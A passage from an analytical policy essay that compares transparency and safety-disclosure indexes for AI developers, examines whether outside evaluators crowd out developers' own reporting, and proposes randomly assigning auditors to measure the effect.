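The researchers list changes since 2024 for six companies, and all six scored lower in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

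However, the averages are not comparable. The researchers revised the 100 items heavily for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to submit reports, in which they published information on about 17 items for the first time. In 2025 some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit a report, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher.

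The index also contains little about safety findings. Only five of its 100 items are in its risk category, and two of those cover which outsiders evaluated the model. A developer can therefore gain points by working with outside testers, even if it reports less itself. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Outside safety tests reveal almost nothing about these subjects, so the tests are unlikely to have made developers less willing to discuss them.

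Customers may influence disclosure more than evaluators do. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses get about five times as many points as the rest for information on how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers often need this information before they can buy. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company values transparency, not industry-wide pressure.

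By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's grades mostly rose. OpenAI scored 2.10 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), where an A is worth 4, and 2.28 a year later. Of the seven companies in both editions, six improved and xAI declined, and the average rose from 1.40 to 1.47. But these grades cover safety in general, and the institute has added indicators since 2025. Half of the risk assessment indicators concern outside testing, so more outside testing would raise this index too, even if developers disclosed nothing more themselves.

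Researchers could not measure the effect of an added evaluator from a trend in disclosure alone, even with a perfect index, because they also need to know what developers would have disclosed without the evaluator. Outside testing grew before both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so it would have to explain both a rise in disclosure and a later fall. Over the same period, competition intensified, copyright suits gave developers a reason to say less about their data, and new laws required them to say more about risk.

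Developers also decide when to invite outside auditors. A developer that expects good results may both publish more and admit more auditors, which would make auditors appear to encourage disclosure. A developer that has just had a serious incident may do the same, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. And a public index misses what developers tell regulators in confidence, so public reporting could fall while regulators receive more reports.

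### Where outsiders report and developers do not

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compares developers' reports with outsiders' in more detail. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It scores each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one described in enough detail to understand properly.

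Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. The gap is partly due to the researchers finding the outside studies by searching for these subjects. It is less relevant here than the decline in several developers' reporting over time, especially on bias and environmental costs. Meta evaluated bias in some detail for its early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest. Across all developers, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025.

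The breakdown by subject suggests that this is not crowding out, even though it looks like it. If outsiders' work had displaced developers' reports, developers should have said least about the subjects that outsiders covered best. But both groups reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and hardly anybody reported on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Developers cut back most on reporting the energy used to train a model, which outsiders can't measure unless the developer gives them data.

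Both groups could be reporting on the subjects that are easier to measure, which could hide a small crowding-out effect. But Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, who gave other reasons for the decline. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run these evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect the business directly or satisfy a regulation.

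These answers are consistent with companies having a reason not to disclose, since reporting a bad result may damage a company's reputation and it rarely suffers for staying silent. Some crowding out is therefore still possible, and the interviews only suggest that other influences were larger. The study also excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR and AISI because those evaluations cover other dangers, so it provides no direct evidence about tests for hacking or biological weapons.

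Among open models, which anyone can download, outsiders mostly evaluate the popular ones. If this attention strongly affected what developers disclose, documentation for popular and obscure models should differ in how much it covers safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related terms in the documents that accompany open models, and found that the count depended more on who developed the model than on how popular it was. Meta and Google used more of these terms, and Alibaba used fewer for its Qwen models. The measure is crude because a developer can mention safety often without reporting any results.

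Regulators could get better evidence by applying the Gujarat method to individual evaluations. Developers would first register the tests they planned to run on a model. The regulator would then assign an additional auditor to a random half of those tests and compare how many results the developer reported in each half. The comparison would still be imperfect, because an auditor's report on one danger could change what the developer said about another, much as the published accounts of some German companies affected their neighbours.
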